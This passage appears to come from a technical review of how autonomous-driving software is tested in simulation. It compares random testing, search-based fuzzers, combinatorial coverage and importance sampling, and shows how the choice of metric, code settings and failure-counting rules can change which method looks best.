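Z is the set of failing grid points and A is the set of failures found. A lower value is better, and 0 means the method found every failing grid point.

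In the motorway scene, for example, if the lead car brakes at the moment of the cut-in, every cut-in gap below 23.25 m ends in a crash. A grid with gaps of 15, 17, 19, 21 and 23 m therefore has five failing points. Suppose one method finds five crashes, at 15.0, 15.1, 15.2, 15.3 and 15.4 m. The grid points are 0, 1.6, 3.6, 5.6 and 7.6 m from the nearest of these, so the CID is 3.68 m. If another method finds only two crashes, at 17 and 21 m, the distances are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2 m, and the CID is 1.2 m. Measured by CID, the second method covers the region about three times as well, although it finds fewer crashes.

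An extra failure can lower the CID or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so the measure, if anything, favours methods that find many failures.

### What the map showed

Sorokin and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 simulations and ran each method ten times. Besides NSGA-II, they tested OMOPSO, a swarm method in which candidate scenarios move towards the best ones found so far. They tuned the guided methods in preliminary experiments. The table gives each method's average CID for each oracle, and it includes a version of NSGA-II that they modified to explore more.

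| Share of the grid that fails | Random testing | NSGA-II | NSGA-II, modified | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing covered the failure region best under all three oracles. Its lead over NSGA-II and OMOPSO was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II on the smallest region.

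The ranking reverses when the methods are compared by number of failures, with NSGA-II finding more than random testing. In one run with the loosest oracle, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found 89. In one run with the strictest oracle, they found 111 and 10. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, but its failures formed tight clusters, while those from random testing were scattered across the region. Guided search does not always find more failures than random testing, since OMOPSO found fewer in both of these runs.

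The second system in the study, a neural network that reads handwritten digits, gave the same result. Between 18 and 27 per cent of its grid failed, and random testing covered those failures significantly better than either guided method.

The modified NSGA-II also scores tests on their distance from earlier ones, and it replaces the worst-ranked scenarios in each generation with random ones. This replacement, called repopulation, resembles a mild form of AV-FUZZER's restart. Together, the two additions closed an average of 52.1 per cent of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing, with about 61 per cent for valet parking and 44 per cent for the digits. The modified version was still significantly worse than random testing in four of the six cases. It also did worse in the other two, valet parking with the two stricter oracles, but there the difference could be due to chance. The extra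 exploration also reduced the number of failures found in the run with the loosest oracle, from 429 to 137. Sorokin and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, so either could account for the gain.

A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), applies the same two ideas to chatbots and in-car voice assistants in more than a million tests. Guided search found far more failures than random testing in nearly all set-ups. Compared with plain guided search, adding diversity and repopulation again found fewer failures but a wider range of types. The trade-off therefore also appears outside driving, though sentences differ too much from traffic for the size of the effect to carry over.

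### Why nobody can map heavy traffic this way

The map was feasible because the test had only three variables. A second pedestrian, with a speed and a starting time, would bring the number to five. Testing 25 values of each would require 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, simulations, which would take three to six years at the pace of the valet-parking tests. A third pedestrian would multiply the time by 625, to at least 1,900 years.

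A coarser grid needs fewer simulations. With 10 values per variable, five variables need 100,000, which take 11 to 23 days. But a coarse grid represents small failure regions poorly. In the valet-parking test, a grid of 1,000 points has only about four failures under the strictest oracle, and random testing's CID is 0.38 instead of 0.27.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest substituting either a fast approximation of the system under test or mathematical test functions whose failure regions are known. The test functions can expose a weak search method, but they do not model traffic. An approximation would have to be accurate for rare combinations of road-user behaviour, for which it would have the least training data.

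### A replication in which the lead disappeared

A more basic problem with counting failures is that the program may count them differently for each method. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presented MORLOT, a tool that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring a reward. While a test is running, MORLOT controls one vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle, one pedestrian and the weather, changing each in small steps such as slightly more throttle.

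Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser in CARLA against six requirements, including staying in lane and not hitting the vehicle ahead. In ten four-hour runs on each of three routes, MORLOT caused violations of significantly more requirements than random testing. It produced a collision with the vehicle ahead in 22 of the 30 runs, while random testing produced none.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 20 runs per route. They found a setting in the published code, undocumented at first, that determines whether the program detects collisions with the simulator's collision sensors or only from the calculated distance between the vehicles. By default, random testing used only the distance. In most collisions the distance came close to zero without reaching it, so random testing missed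 them. MORLOT detected them because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor registered a collision.

| Violations per run | MORLOT | Random testing with sensors | Random testing, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Giamattei and colleagues reproduced MORLOT's original lead over random testing when they used the default setting, but found no significant difference on any route with the sensors on. Two other guided methods, MOSA and FITEST, had failed to beat random testing in the original study. They too recorded no collisions with the vehicle ahead, so the same setting may have affected them, and their results are weak evidence against guided search.

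Giamattei and colleagues trace MORLOT's poor learning to two design faults. It stored its experience in a table with a row for each exact combination of positions, speeds and other values. The same combination rarely came up twice, so MORLOT could seldom use what it had stored. It also pursued whichever unmet goal gave the highest reward. After it had caused the easy violations, that goal was often a collision with a fixed object, which no method produced in any run.

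They then built a learner that pursued only collisions with the vehicle ahead and used a neural network instead of a table. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but did significantly worse on the left-turn route. Its reward rose as the two vehicles got closer. On the left turn, it learned to bring them closer by steering in a way that rarely led to a crash. The fitness landscape there was misleading, much as in the example of the van on the hard shoulder.

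Random testing did well on the left turn partly because of how the actions were encoded. Only 4 of the 17 available actions change the steering or throttle of the vehicle ahead, and random choices among them tend to cancel out. That vehicle therefore went almost straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked the lane. With a different set of actions, random testing could have done much worse.

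In the collisions on all three routes, the vehicle ahead stopped partly in TransFuser's lane and TransFuser failed to avoid it. The new learner's higher collision count is good evidence that it produces this failure faster, but not that it finds more kinds of failure.

Researchers in this field seldom repeat each other's experiments. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which surveys tools that replace some simulations with a fast approximation, found that none of the papers it covered tried to replicate another's approach. Without replication, a tool's lead over random testing could be due to a setting like the one in MORLOT's code.

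### Results that favour guided search

Another test with one pedestrian contrasts most clearly with the valet-parking results. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, had a pedestrian cross the road in front of Apollo 6.0 and varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the weather and the time of day. With a limit of 200 simulations, a genetic algorithm caused twice as many collisions as random testing. Its failures were also further apart, with an average distance from one failure to the others of 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

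The difference may be partly due to the measure used, the average distance between failures. In the motorway example, crashes at 15 and 23 m are 8 m apart, while crashes at 17 and 21 m are 4 m apart. The wider pair scores twice as high on this measure, but its CID is worse, at 1.6 m compared with 1.2 m. A search that pushes its variables to the ends of their ranges can have a large average distance between failures and still find none in the middle of the region.

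The search also used one combined score, so the Pareto argument does not apply to it. Many of the collisions did not happen again when Ebadi and colleagues repeated the same test, which makes both counts less reliable. The evidence on diversity is mixed. Sorokin and colleagues cite a lane-keeping study by Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol in which random search produced more varied tests than NSGA-II.

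Covering more scenarios does not necessarily reveal more faults either. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) divided road maps into 216 classes by three distances, such as how far the car starts from its destination. Their guided method generated maps at random but simulated only those in a class it had not yet tried. In the same computing time, it covered about 80 per cent of the classes and random testing covered 36 per cent, but both methods found all seven faults planted in the car's software.

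Hawkins and Alexander picked faults that were easy to trigger, because the car had accidents in about a third of runs even without a planted fault, and accidents caused by rarer faults would have been hard to tell apart from these. The guided maps revealed slightly more faults each, 5.05 on average compared with 4.50. The advantage was largest for two faults that matter only when the car overtakes. Hawkins and Alexander expect guidance to help more with faults that need several conditions or a particular sequence of events, but their experiment did not include such faults.

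Guided and random search can also find different failures. In *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025), a study of control-software models, both methods found failures in all ten runs on one model, but the failures violated different requirements. A tester would therefore learn more from using both methods, even though they had the same number of successful runs.

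### How the share of failures changes the result

Much of this disagreement depends on how common the failures are. By the rule of three, 2,000 random tests have a 95 per cent chance of hitting a given part of the failure region at least once if that part occupies 0.15 per cent of the scenario space. In the valet-parking test, 0.15 per cent of the space is about 4 per cent of the failure region under the loosest oracle, but 38 per cent under the strictest. Random testing therefore covers the larger region in finer detail. This is consistent with the measured results: NSGA-II's CID was 3.2 times that of random testing for the largest region and 1.6 times for the smallest.

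If a failure occurs in 1 run in 8,000, as in the earlier example with three conditions, 2,000 random tests have a 78 per cent chance of missing it. Many driving tests use far fewer simulations, such as the roughly 333 per method in Li and colleagues' comparison.

Random testing should therefore find a wider range of failures when they are common enough for the test budget to produce dozens of them and the score concentrates a guided search in a small part of the scenario space. Guided search should do better when random testing finds few or no failures, provided the score improves as scenarios get closer to those failures. Failures that need several road users are more likely to be rare, which favours guided search, but they are also more likely to involve conditions that a simple distance score does not measure.

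The random runs that a tester sets aside to bound the failure rate can also help in choosing between more random testing and a guided search. If 100 of these runs produce ten failures, the best use of the time may be to do more random runs and sort the results carefully. If they produce none, a guided search is worth trying.

Adaptive random testing is a compromise between the two. It picks each new test to lie far from earlier ones that passed, without using a fitness function. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) explains that failures tend to occupy connected areas of the input space, so the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too. AV-FUZZER's restarts and PtoP's choice of starting positions both use this idea. But in a space with many variables, even well-spread tests leave large gaps, and a failure that needs several exact timings can fall inside one.

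## Evaluations of fuzzers built for interactions among road users

AV-FUZZER's score depends on the space around the ego vehicle, so the fuzzer cannot favour a combination of behaviours until that combination changes the space. Several later fuzzers try to account for how road users affect each other. Their developers report finding more failures, and more varied ones, than earlier tools did. It is harder to establish whether these fuzzers reach rare combinations, because each has its own rule for deciding when two failures differ.

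### Traffic that reacts

In most driving fuzzers, scripted vehicles carry out their instructions whatever the ego vehicle does. DoppelTest instead runs several copies of Apollo in one scene. It varies each copy's starting point and destination, and Apollo does the driving. According to Yang and colleagues, its genetic algorithm favours scenarios with small distances, many different driving decisions, overlapping paths and many violations.

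If two copies of Apollo collide, no reckless script caused the crash, which removes much of the argument about fault. Traffic that reacts can also produce failures that scripted traffic does not. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a vehicle under test avoids a scripted one. When the same software drives both vehicles between the same points, each adjusts to the other and they collide.

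The drawback is that the fuzzer can no longer command a vehicle to do something dangerous. In the motorway scene, a copy of Apollo would probably not cut in 15 m ahead of a faster vehicle, and the lead car would brake only if the situation called for it. DoppelTest might therefore never produce that crash, although human drivers could cause it.

Cavaleri and colleagues' tool, EVITA, also fills the scene with copies of the ADS but searches for interactions instead of violations. It records an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign probably caused the change. Apollo's planner reports the reason for a new plan. FrenetiX, the other system they tested, makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so EVITA adds up the distances between the old and new planned positions and ignores small changes.

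EVITA then sorts the interactions by the direction in which the plan shifted, such as left or backwards. For each scenario s it counts the interactions in each direction, which gives a vector c(s), and it rewards scenarios whose vector is far from every earlier one:

$$\text{diversity}(s) = \min_{i} \lVert c(s) - c(s_i) \rVert$$

It also rewards a high total number of interactions and a low number of vehicles.

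The counts do not record who affected whom, or when. A vehicle that brakes for two others within a second can get the same counts as one that brakes for them ten seconds apart. Yang and colleagues criticised DriveFuzz for the same weakness. Rewarding small scenes makes failures easier to debug, but it also makes the search more likely to drop a third or fourth vehicle before that vehicle has had any effect.

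### Choosing what to keep and what to change

DriveFuzz, the fuzzer from Kim and colleagues, scores how badly the ego vehicle drives. In Yang and colleagues' worked example, the score is the number of hard accelerations, hard brakings, hard turns and steering errors, plus 1 divided by the smallest distance to another road user. Halving that distance from 4 m to 2 m adds 0.25 to the score, while one more hard braking adds 1. The search can therefore raise the score through erratic driving that has little to do with other road users.

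SimADFuzz, from Yang and colleagues, adds a neural network that uses the positions, speeds and headings of all vehicles over time to predict the probability of a violation. They built two versions of their T-junction scene, one with a third vehicle blocking the ego vehicle's way and one without. DriveFuzz scored both at 22.25, but the network predicted a 48 per cent probability of a violation with the blocking vehicle and 14 per cent without it. An interaction-aware score should distinguish the scenes in this way, but this is a single pair that they chose to illustrate the point.

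When it mutates a scenario, SimADFuzz also replaces any vehicle that travelled less than 10 m during the run or moved steadily away from the ego vehicle, giving the replacement a new random route. This usually brings more traffic near the ego vehicle, but it can discard a vehicle that could have contributed to a failure in a later run. In the earlier example, the van waiting on the hard shoulder would have travelled less than 10 m, so SimADFuzz would remove it before trying a run in which it pulls out.

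Causal-Fuzzer, presented in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, estimates which vehicles matter. It divides the area within 50 m of the ego vehicle into 32 zones and records at each moment which zones are occupied, what the ego vehicle is doing and whether a collision has occurred. It then fits a graph of causes and effects to the data from one run. In one example, a car in the opposite lane has an estimated effect of 0.04 and a car in the next lane 0.73, so guided mutation changes the car in the next lane with a probability of 95 per cent and the car in the opposite lane with a probability of 5 per cent. Half of all mutations are random instead of guided by these estimates.

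The graph comes from a linear model, in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes. The model can include two vehicles as causes of one crash, but it has no term for a danger that exists only when both are present. A lead car that has not yet braked may also show little effect, so guided mutation would seldom change it. The random half of the mutations has to cover such cases.

AutoFuzz, presented in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021), learns from earlier runs but does not explicitly model interactions. After each generation, it trains a small neural network to predict which scenarios will produce a violation. It runs the most promising scenarios, adjusts the less promising ones to raise their predicted likelihood of a violation, and filters out those too similar to violations it has already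 found.

The agents in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) are parts of the testing program. One distorts what the ego vehicle perceives, another compares the run with an undistorted one, and a coordinator uses their shared results to choose what to try next. On a simulated highway, sharing results raised the failure rate from 14 to 52 per 100 scenarios. On a roundabout, where vehicles interact more, the rate was 52 with sharing and 58 without. Sharing barely changed the number of failure types in either setting. The experiment provides little evidence about rare combinations in traffic because the ego vehicle followed simple rules in a lightweight simulator, and the distortions affected its perception instead of other drivers' behaviour.

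### What the comparisons found

Three of these tools have results from repeated runs on Apollo. Each paper uses its own definition of a distinct failure, so those figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| | EVITA | AutoFuzz | Causal-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Apollo, in DoppelTest's test set-up | Apollo 6.0 | Apollo 7.0 |
| Simulator | the one DoppelTest uses | SVL, a later release of LGSVL | LGSVL |
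| Traffic | 2 to 5 copies of Apollo | one vehicle and one pedestrian | scripted vehicles |
| Budget per run | 12 or 24 hours | 240 simulations | 10 hours on each of four driving tasks |
| Repetitions | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| All failures | 53 (DoppelTest 30) | not reported | 98.4 (DoppelTest 42.4, AV-FUZZER 36.4, random 7.5) |
| Distinct failures | 14 (DoppelTest 4) | 76 (best rival 51, AV-FUZZER 16) | 12.9 (AV-FUZZER 6.8, random 5.6, DoppelTest 5.5) |

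Cavaleri and colleagues give two different budgets for Apollo in different places, and do not say whether their collision counts are averages or totals. They also tested FrenetiX in three-hour runs on five suburban and motorway layouts. In these tests, EVITA found more kinds of interaction than DoppelTest and significantly more kinds of collision on every layout. They conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions.

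Their Apollo results do not fit that conclusion. DoppelTest covered slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA but found 4 kinds of collision, while EVITA found 14. Something other than the variety of interactions must have helped EVITA, perhaps that its scenes were smaller or that it did not keep searching for violations it had already found. The experiment also has no baseline with scripted traffic, so it cannot show whether copies of the ADS reveal failures that scripted traffic misses.

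The Causal-Fuzzer experiment compares DoppelTest, with its pedestrians switched off, against AV-FUZZER and random mutation. DoppelTest caused more violations than AV-FUZZER, but those violations covered slightly fewer distinct combinations of traffic, ego action and collision. Random mutation found 5.6 combinations from 7.5 violations, while DoppelTest found 5.5 from 42.4. Two runs per task are too few to interpret small differences, but the pattern resembles the valet-parking results, in which guided search found many failures close together.

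Causal-Fuzzer's own lead looks more solid. It reached the most combinations on all four tasks. Its search rewards new combinations, which are also what the experiment counts, but when its developers removed that goal and kept only the targeted mutation, it still reached 11.0 combinations, well above AV-FUZZER's 6.8. Without the targeted mutation, it reached 7.9. Choosing which vehicle to change therefore seems to have mattered more than rewarding new combinations.

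Zhong and colleagues describe the clearest case of a combination that AV-FUZZER missed. An ego vehicle driven by a neural network turns right behind a slower car, which hides a pedestrian crossing the road. If the car ahead drives at 4 m/s, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian early enough to brake. At 2 m/s, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop. At 3 m/s, it hits the pedestrian. AutoFuzz found this crash, while AV-FUZZER kept producing an easier one, in which the ego vehicle runs into the car ahead.

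AV-FUZZER's repetition of similar scenarios has been attributed to its local search and restarts. If the best scenario stays the same for several generations, every local search starts from copies of it. A restart picks scenarios far from the old ones but does not check that they are far from each other, so the new population can start as a single cluster. AutoFuzz's filter prevents this kind of repetition. On a left turn at a junction without lights, all of AutoFuzz's violations were unique by its own rule, compared with 42, 22 and 10 per cent for the three rivals without such a filter, including AV-FUZZER.

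SimADFuzz has the largest reported lead over other fuzzers, but the evidence that interactions explain that lead is the weakest. In ten hours on InterFuser in CARLA, it found 111 unique violations, compared with 50 for DriveFuzz and 10 for AV-FUZZER. On LMDrive, an ADS built around a large language model, the figures were 55, 31 and 6. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They count two violations as different if they happen more than 10 seconds or 30 m apart, so a fuzzer can raise its count by sending the ego vehicle to new places. On one of the two maps, SimADFuzz's routes covered 47 per cent of the road points and DriveFuzz's covered 12 per cent. AV-FUZZER's covered 3 per cent because it never changes the ego vehicle's route.

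Only 20 of the 111 violations were collisions. In the others, the ego vehicle crossed a solid line or got stuck. Yang and colleagues describe five collisions from the two systems in detail, and none needs more than one other road user. In one, the ego vehicle changes lanes into a car beside it, and in another it leaves the road in fog and hits a sign. These collisions reveal real weaknesses, but a simpler fuzzer could produce most of them.

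SimADFuzz's directed mutation has somewhat better support, because the fuzzer stopped finding new violations without it. With the same scoring, directed mutation led to three collisions in three hours and random mutation led to one, but counts this small are weak evidence about collisions.

Changing the starting scenes, or seeds, can also improve existing fuzzers without any change to the search. Tu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, build detailed traffic scenes from a written description and a photograph. Two existing fuzzers found 33 to 124 per cent more failures with these scenes than with the same number of their usual seeds. A new tool's advantage may therefore come partly from its seeds, which is a reason to give every method in a comparison the same ones, as Yang and colleagues did.

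### Covering combinations systematically

In combinatorial testing, which needs no score, the tester gives each scenario parameter a short list of values and builds a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t parameters appears at least once. *Comparing two systematic approaches for testing automated driving* distinguishes this method, which looks for harmful interactions among predefined values, from a search for the harmful values themselves.

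With ten parameters of five values each, there are 5¹⁰ full combinations, or about 9.8 million. But there are only 45 ways to choose two parameters, and each pair of parameters has 25 combinations of values, so two-way coverage has 1,125 items to tick off:

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 1{,}125 \qquad\qquad \binom{10}{3} \times 5^3 = 15{,}000$$

Each test covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering all pairs therefore takes at least 25 tests and covering all triples at least 125, though practical test sets need somewhat more. At AV-FUZZER's 3.6 minutes per simulation, 125 tests take seven and a half hours.

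A test set that covers all triples of parameter values is guaranteed to contain at least one failing test if the ADS fails whenever three parameters have particular values, but not if the failure needs more than three. Random testing would take 125 tests on average to hit a given triple, and would still have missed it after 125 tests 37 per cent of the time. The main gain over random testing is therefore certainty, with only a modest gain in speed. The 333 random tests that fit into 20 hours would be expected to cover 93 per cent of all triples, but only 41 per cent of combinations of four values.

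The words "whenever three parameters have particular values" exclude crashes that also depend on other parameters. In the example of the van on the hard shoulder, a slow car ahead of the ego vehicle prevents the crash, so the crash also requires that car to be absent. A test set can cover the van's position and timing without combining them with a clear road. A tester therefore needs to know how many parameters a typical crash depends on. Nica examines this question for two automatic emergency braking systems in *Analysing experimental results*.

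Continuous values cause a more basic problem, because tests can include only some of them. In the motorway scene, suppose the tester divides the cut-in gaps from 15 to 65 m into five equal ranges, does the same with the 20-second braking window, and tests every pair of midpoints. The most dangerous of these 25 tests has a gap of 20 m and braking after 2 seconds. With braking at 2 seconds, only gaps below 16.25 m lead to a crash, so all 25 tests pass. The tests cover every pair of ranges, yet about 1.1 per cent of random runs would crash. The same problem could have affected the actual experiment with the hidden pedestrian. If the tester had chosen speeds of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s for the car ahead, even all 9.8 million combinations would have left out 3 m/s, the speed at which that crash occurred.

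The tester can set timing as a parameter, but only in steps this coarse, and cannot set how road users react. When copies of the ADS drive the other vehicles, the tester controls their starting points and destinations, but covering every three-way combination of these settings does not ensure that any particular interaction takes place. EVITA's map of interactions is a useful complement because it measures what happened in the runs, but it records each interaction separately and does not show which ones occurred together.

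Combinatorial testing has a clear stopping point, which fuzzing lacks. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for driving and lists deciding when to stop among the problems that make such testing hard. The measure used in combinatorial testing, t-way coverage, can also be applied to tests generated by other methods. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests using it for autonomous systems because the usual measures of code coverage do not work for many machine-learning components. A tester could calculate the t-way coverage of a finished fuzzing campaign and then run the combinations it never tried.

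### When two failures are different

A tester mostly wants to know how many separate faults the ADS has. Developers of driving fuzzers often describe the failures they find as diverse, but none of the automatic rules for telling failures apart directly measures the number of faults, and each can count one fault twice.

| Tool | Two failures differ if | How one fault could count twice |
|---|---|---|
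| EVITA | the point of impact, relative speed or relative angle falls into another class | the same failed overtaking ends in an impact at 9 km/h and at 11 km/h |
| AutoFuzz | enough of the scenario's settings differ | the same late braking happens in different weather behind a different type of car |
| Causal-Fuzzer | the estimated links between occupied zones, ego actions and collision differ | another vehicle is 12 m away in one run and 13 m away in the other |
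| SimADFuzz | they happen more than 10 seconds or 30 m apart | the same steering error happens at two bends |

There is evidence for at least two of these. Cavaleri and colleagues report that the collisions clustered at a relative angle of about 20 degrees and came from failed overtaking, so the 14 kinds of collision on Apollo may reflect only a few faults. Yang and colleagues found that LMDrive sometimes misread lane markings, steered too little in turns and hit roadside barriers. Under their rule, each new bend where this happens counts as another unique violation.

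The number of unique violations also depends on how strict the rule for counting them is. Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds for AutoFuzz, with 300 simulations each, and the count ranged from 0 to 175. AutoFuzz found more unique violations than the other methods at every setting where any method found one, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts.

Their retraining experiment gives a rough idea of how much the causes overlap. For each of four driving tasks, they took 200 violations by a neural-network driver and set half aside. They then retrained the network on the scenarios in the other half that a rule-based driver could complete. The retrained network passed between 75 and 100 of the 100 scenarios set aside for each task. So little retraining would be unlikely to fix most of those violations if their causes were unrelated. Some may have disappeared without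 a real fix, though, because any slight change in driving can prevent a crash that happens at 3 m/s but not at 2 or 4 m/s.

An evaluation can also make the opposite mistake and treat separate faults as one. Zhong and colleagues examined two crashes in which Apollo was turning left at the same junction. In one, it detected a crossing pedestrian too late to stop. In the other, it tracked an oncoming truck without difficulty but planned its speed badly. A rule that groups crashes by time and place could count them as one fault, although the first fault lies in perception and the second in planning. Li and colleagues' third type of violation, in which a slow car drifts into Apollo's lane, also combined a prediction fault with a planning fault.

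Testers can determine whether two failures have the same cause only by tracing a crash through the software, or by repairing the suspected fault and running the scenario again. This takes far more work than sorting crashes by speed or position. Zhong and colleagues report such an investigation for two of Apollo's crashes, but AutoFuzz found an average of 76 unique violations per run, so nobody knows how many separate faults caused them.

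## Rare-event simulation: estimating how often failures occur

Rare-event simulation estimates the probability of a failure in ordinary traffic, whereas a fuzzer can show only that the failure exists. A developer with dozens of violations to fix wants to know which ones a large fleet would encounter every week and which it might never encounter.

The estimate needs a traffic model, which is a probability distribution over what the other road users do. These probabilities should match real traffic, so researchers usually fit the model to recordings of human driving, whereas a fuzzer's designers choose the ranges in its encoding. If the simulator draws its runs from the model, the share that fail is an estimate of how often the ADS would fail on such roads.

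Plain sampling, which draws runs directly from the model, would need about a million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10 per cent, according to the formula from O'Kelly and colleagues. At AV-FUZZER's pace, that would take almost seven years.

### How importance sampling works

Let P(x) be the probability of run x under the traffic model, and let A(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of P(x) over all failing runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), the probability of the same run under some other distribution, changes nothing:

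$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,A(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,A(x)$$

The tester can therefore draw n runs from q, which makes dangerous behaviour more common, and give each failure the weight P(x)/q(x):

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose that in the motorway scene a tight cut-in happens in 1 per cent of trips, the lead car brakes early in 1 per cent, the two are independent, and the ADS crashes if and only if both happen. It then crashes in 1 trip in 10,000. A sampler that gives each event a 50 per cent chance produces the crash in a quarter of its runs, and each crash has a weight of (0.01 × 0.01)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004. In 300 runs the tester should see about 75 crashes, which gives an estimate of 75 × 0.0004/300, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is 10 per cent, so these 300 runs (18 hours) give the same precision as a million runs at the original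 probabilities.

A perfect sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, and one run would give the exact failure probability, p. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody can build this sampler, because its weights require knowing p in advance. Practical methods try to approximate it.

### A sampler that misses one type of failure

The formula gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero for every failing run that can occur under the traffic model. Suppose the same ADS also hits the van that pulls out from the hard shoulder, and that this happens in 3 trips in 10,000. The true failure rate is now 4 in 10,000. If the van never pulls out in the sampled runs, the estimate is still 1 in 10,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. Adding more runs narrows this interval but does not move it towards the true rate.

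Giving an event a tiny probability in the sampler is hardly better than giving it none. If the van pulls out in 1 in 100,000 of the sampler's runs, the formula is correct on average, because that rare run has an average weight of 30. But a campaign of 300 runs has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Of 1,000 such campaigns, about 997 would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and the other three would give about 1 in 10.

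This can happen even in very simple problems. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with two variables and three failure regions. Adaptive samplers shift towards the failures they have already found, so they can easily miss the third region. One of the samplers compared in the paper did miss it and gave a biased estimate. To avoid this, the paper uses a distribution with heavier tails, which more often draws points far from the known failures. Another precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the traffic model itself. This prevents any weight from exceeding 10, but those runs include the van only as often as ordinary traffic does.

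### O'Kelly and colleagues' motorway experiment

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, including one that drove from camera images. They define risk as the probability that a safety measure f falls to a threshold γ or below:

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

Here P₀ is the traffic model, X is a run drawn from it, and f is the lowest time to collision during the run. The traffic model used neural networks trained to imitate drivers recorded on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Each run simulated the ego vehicle and five others on a 2 km stretch of that road.

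The sampler was built with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, selects a small share with the lowest time to collision (1 per cent in the main experiments), changes the sampling distribution to make such runs more likely, and repeats. The sampler could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 network weights that determine how the other drivers behave. It learned to box in the ego vehicle and to make the vehicles behind it 20 per cent faster.

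O'Kelly and colleagues report that the sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table gives some of their estimates as events per 100,000 runs, with standard errors. Both methods used 100,000 runs for the laser-scanner system and 50,000 for the camera system.

| Driving system | Threshold | Plain sampling | Learned sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly laser scanner | 0.14 s | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
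| Mainly laser scanner | 0.20 s | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |
| Camera | 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| Camera | 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |

The sampler helped most with the rarest events and not at all at 0.20 seconds. These figures leave out the runs used to train it. For the laser-scanner system, training took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). If all 600,000 runs had gone to plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about half the sampler's. For the camera system, training took only 20,000 runs, so the sampler kept its advantage.

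The learned sampler's estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at seven of the eight thresholds. This count includes comparisons with a 1.3-million-run reference for the laser-scanner system. At two thresholds the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds for each system share the same runs, so the eight comparisons are not independent, and chance could explain the pattern. But a sampler that neglected one kind of dangerous event would also produce it.

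### Dense reinforcement learning

In a longer drive, the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each time step:

$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here s_k is the traffic situation at step k, and u_k is what the other vehicles do next. If a sampler changes the other vehicles' behaviour at every step, the weights vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. For example, if each changed step raises the average squared weight by 10 per cent, three changed steps raise it by a third, but 100 raise it almost 14,000-fold.

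In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues depart from the traffic model as little as possible. The other vehicles follow the model except at critical moments, when a crash could soon happen. At such a moment, the sampler picks the most dangerous vehicle, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a hostile manoeuvre. The network learns only from critical moments, as Liu and Feng propose for overcoming the curse of rarity.

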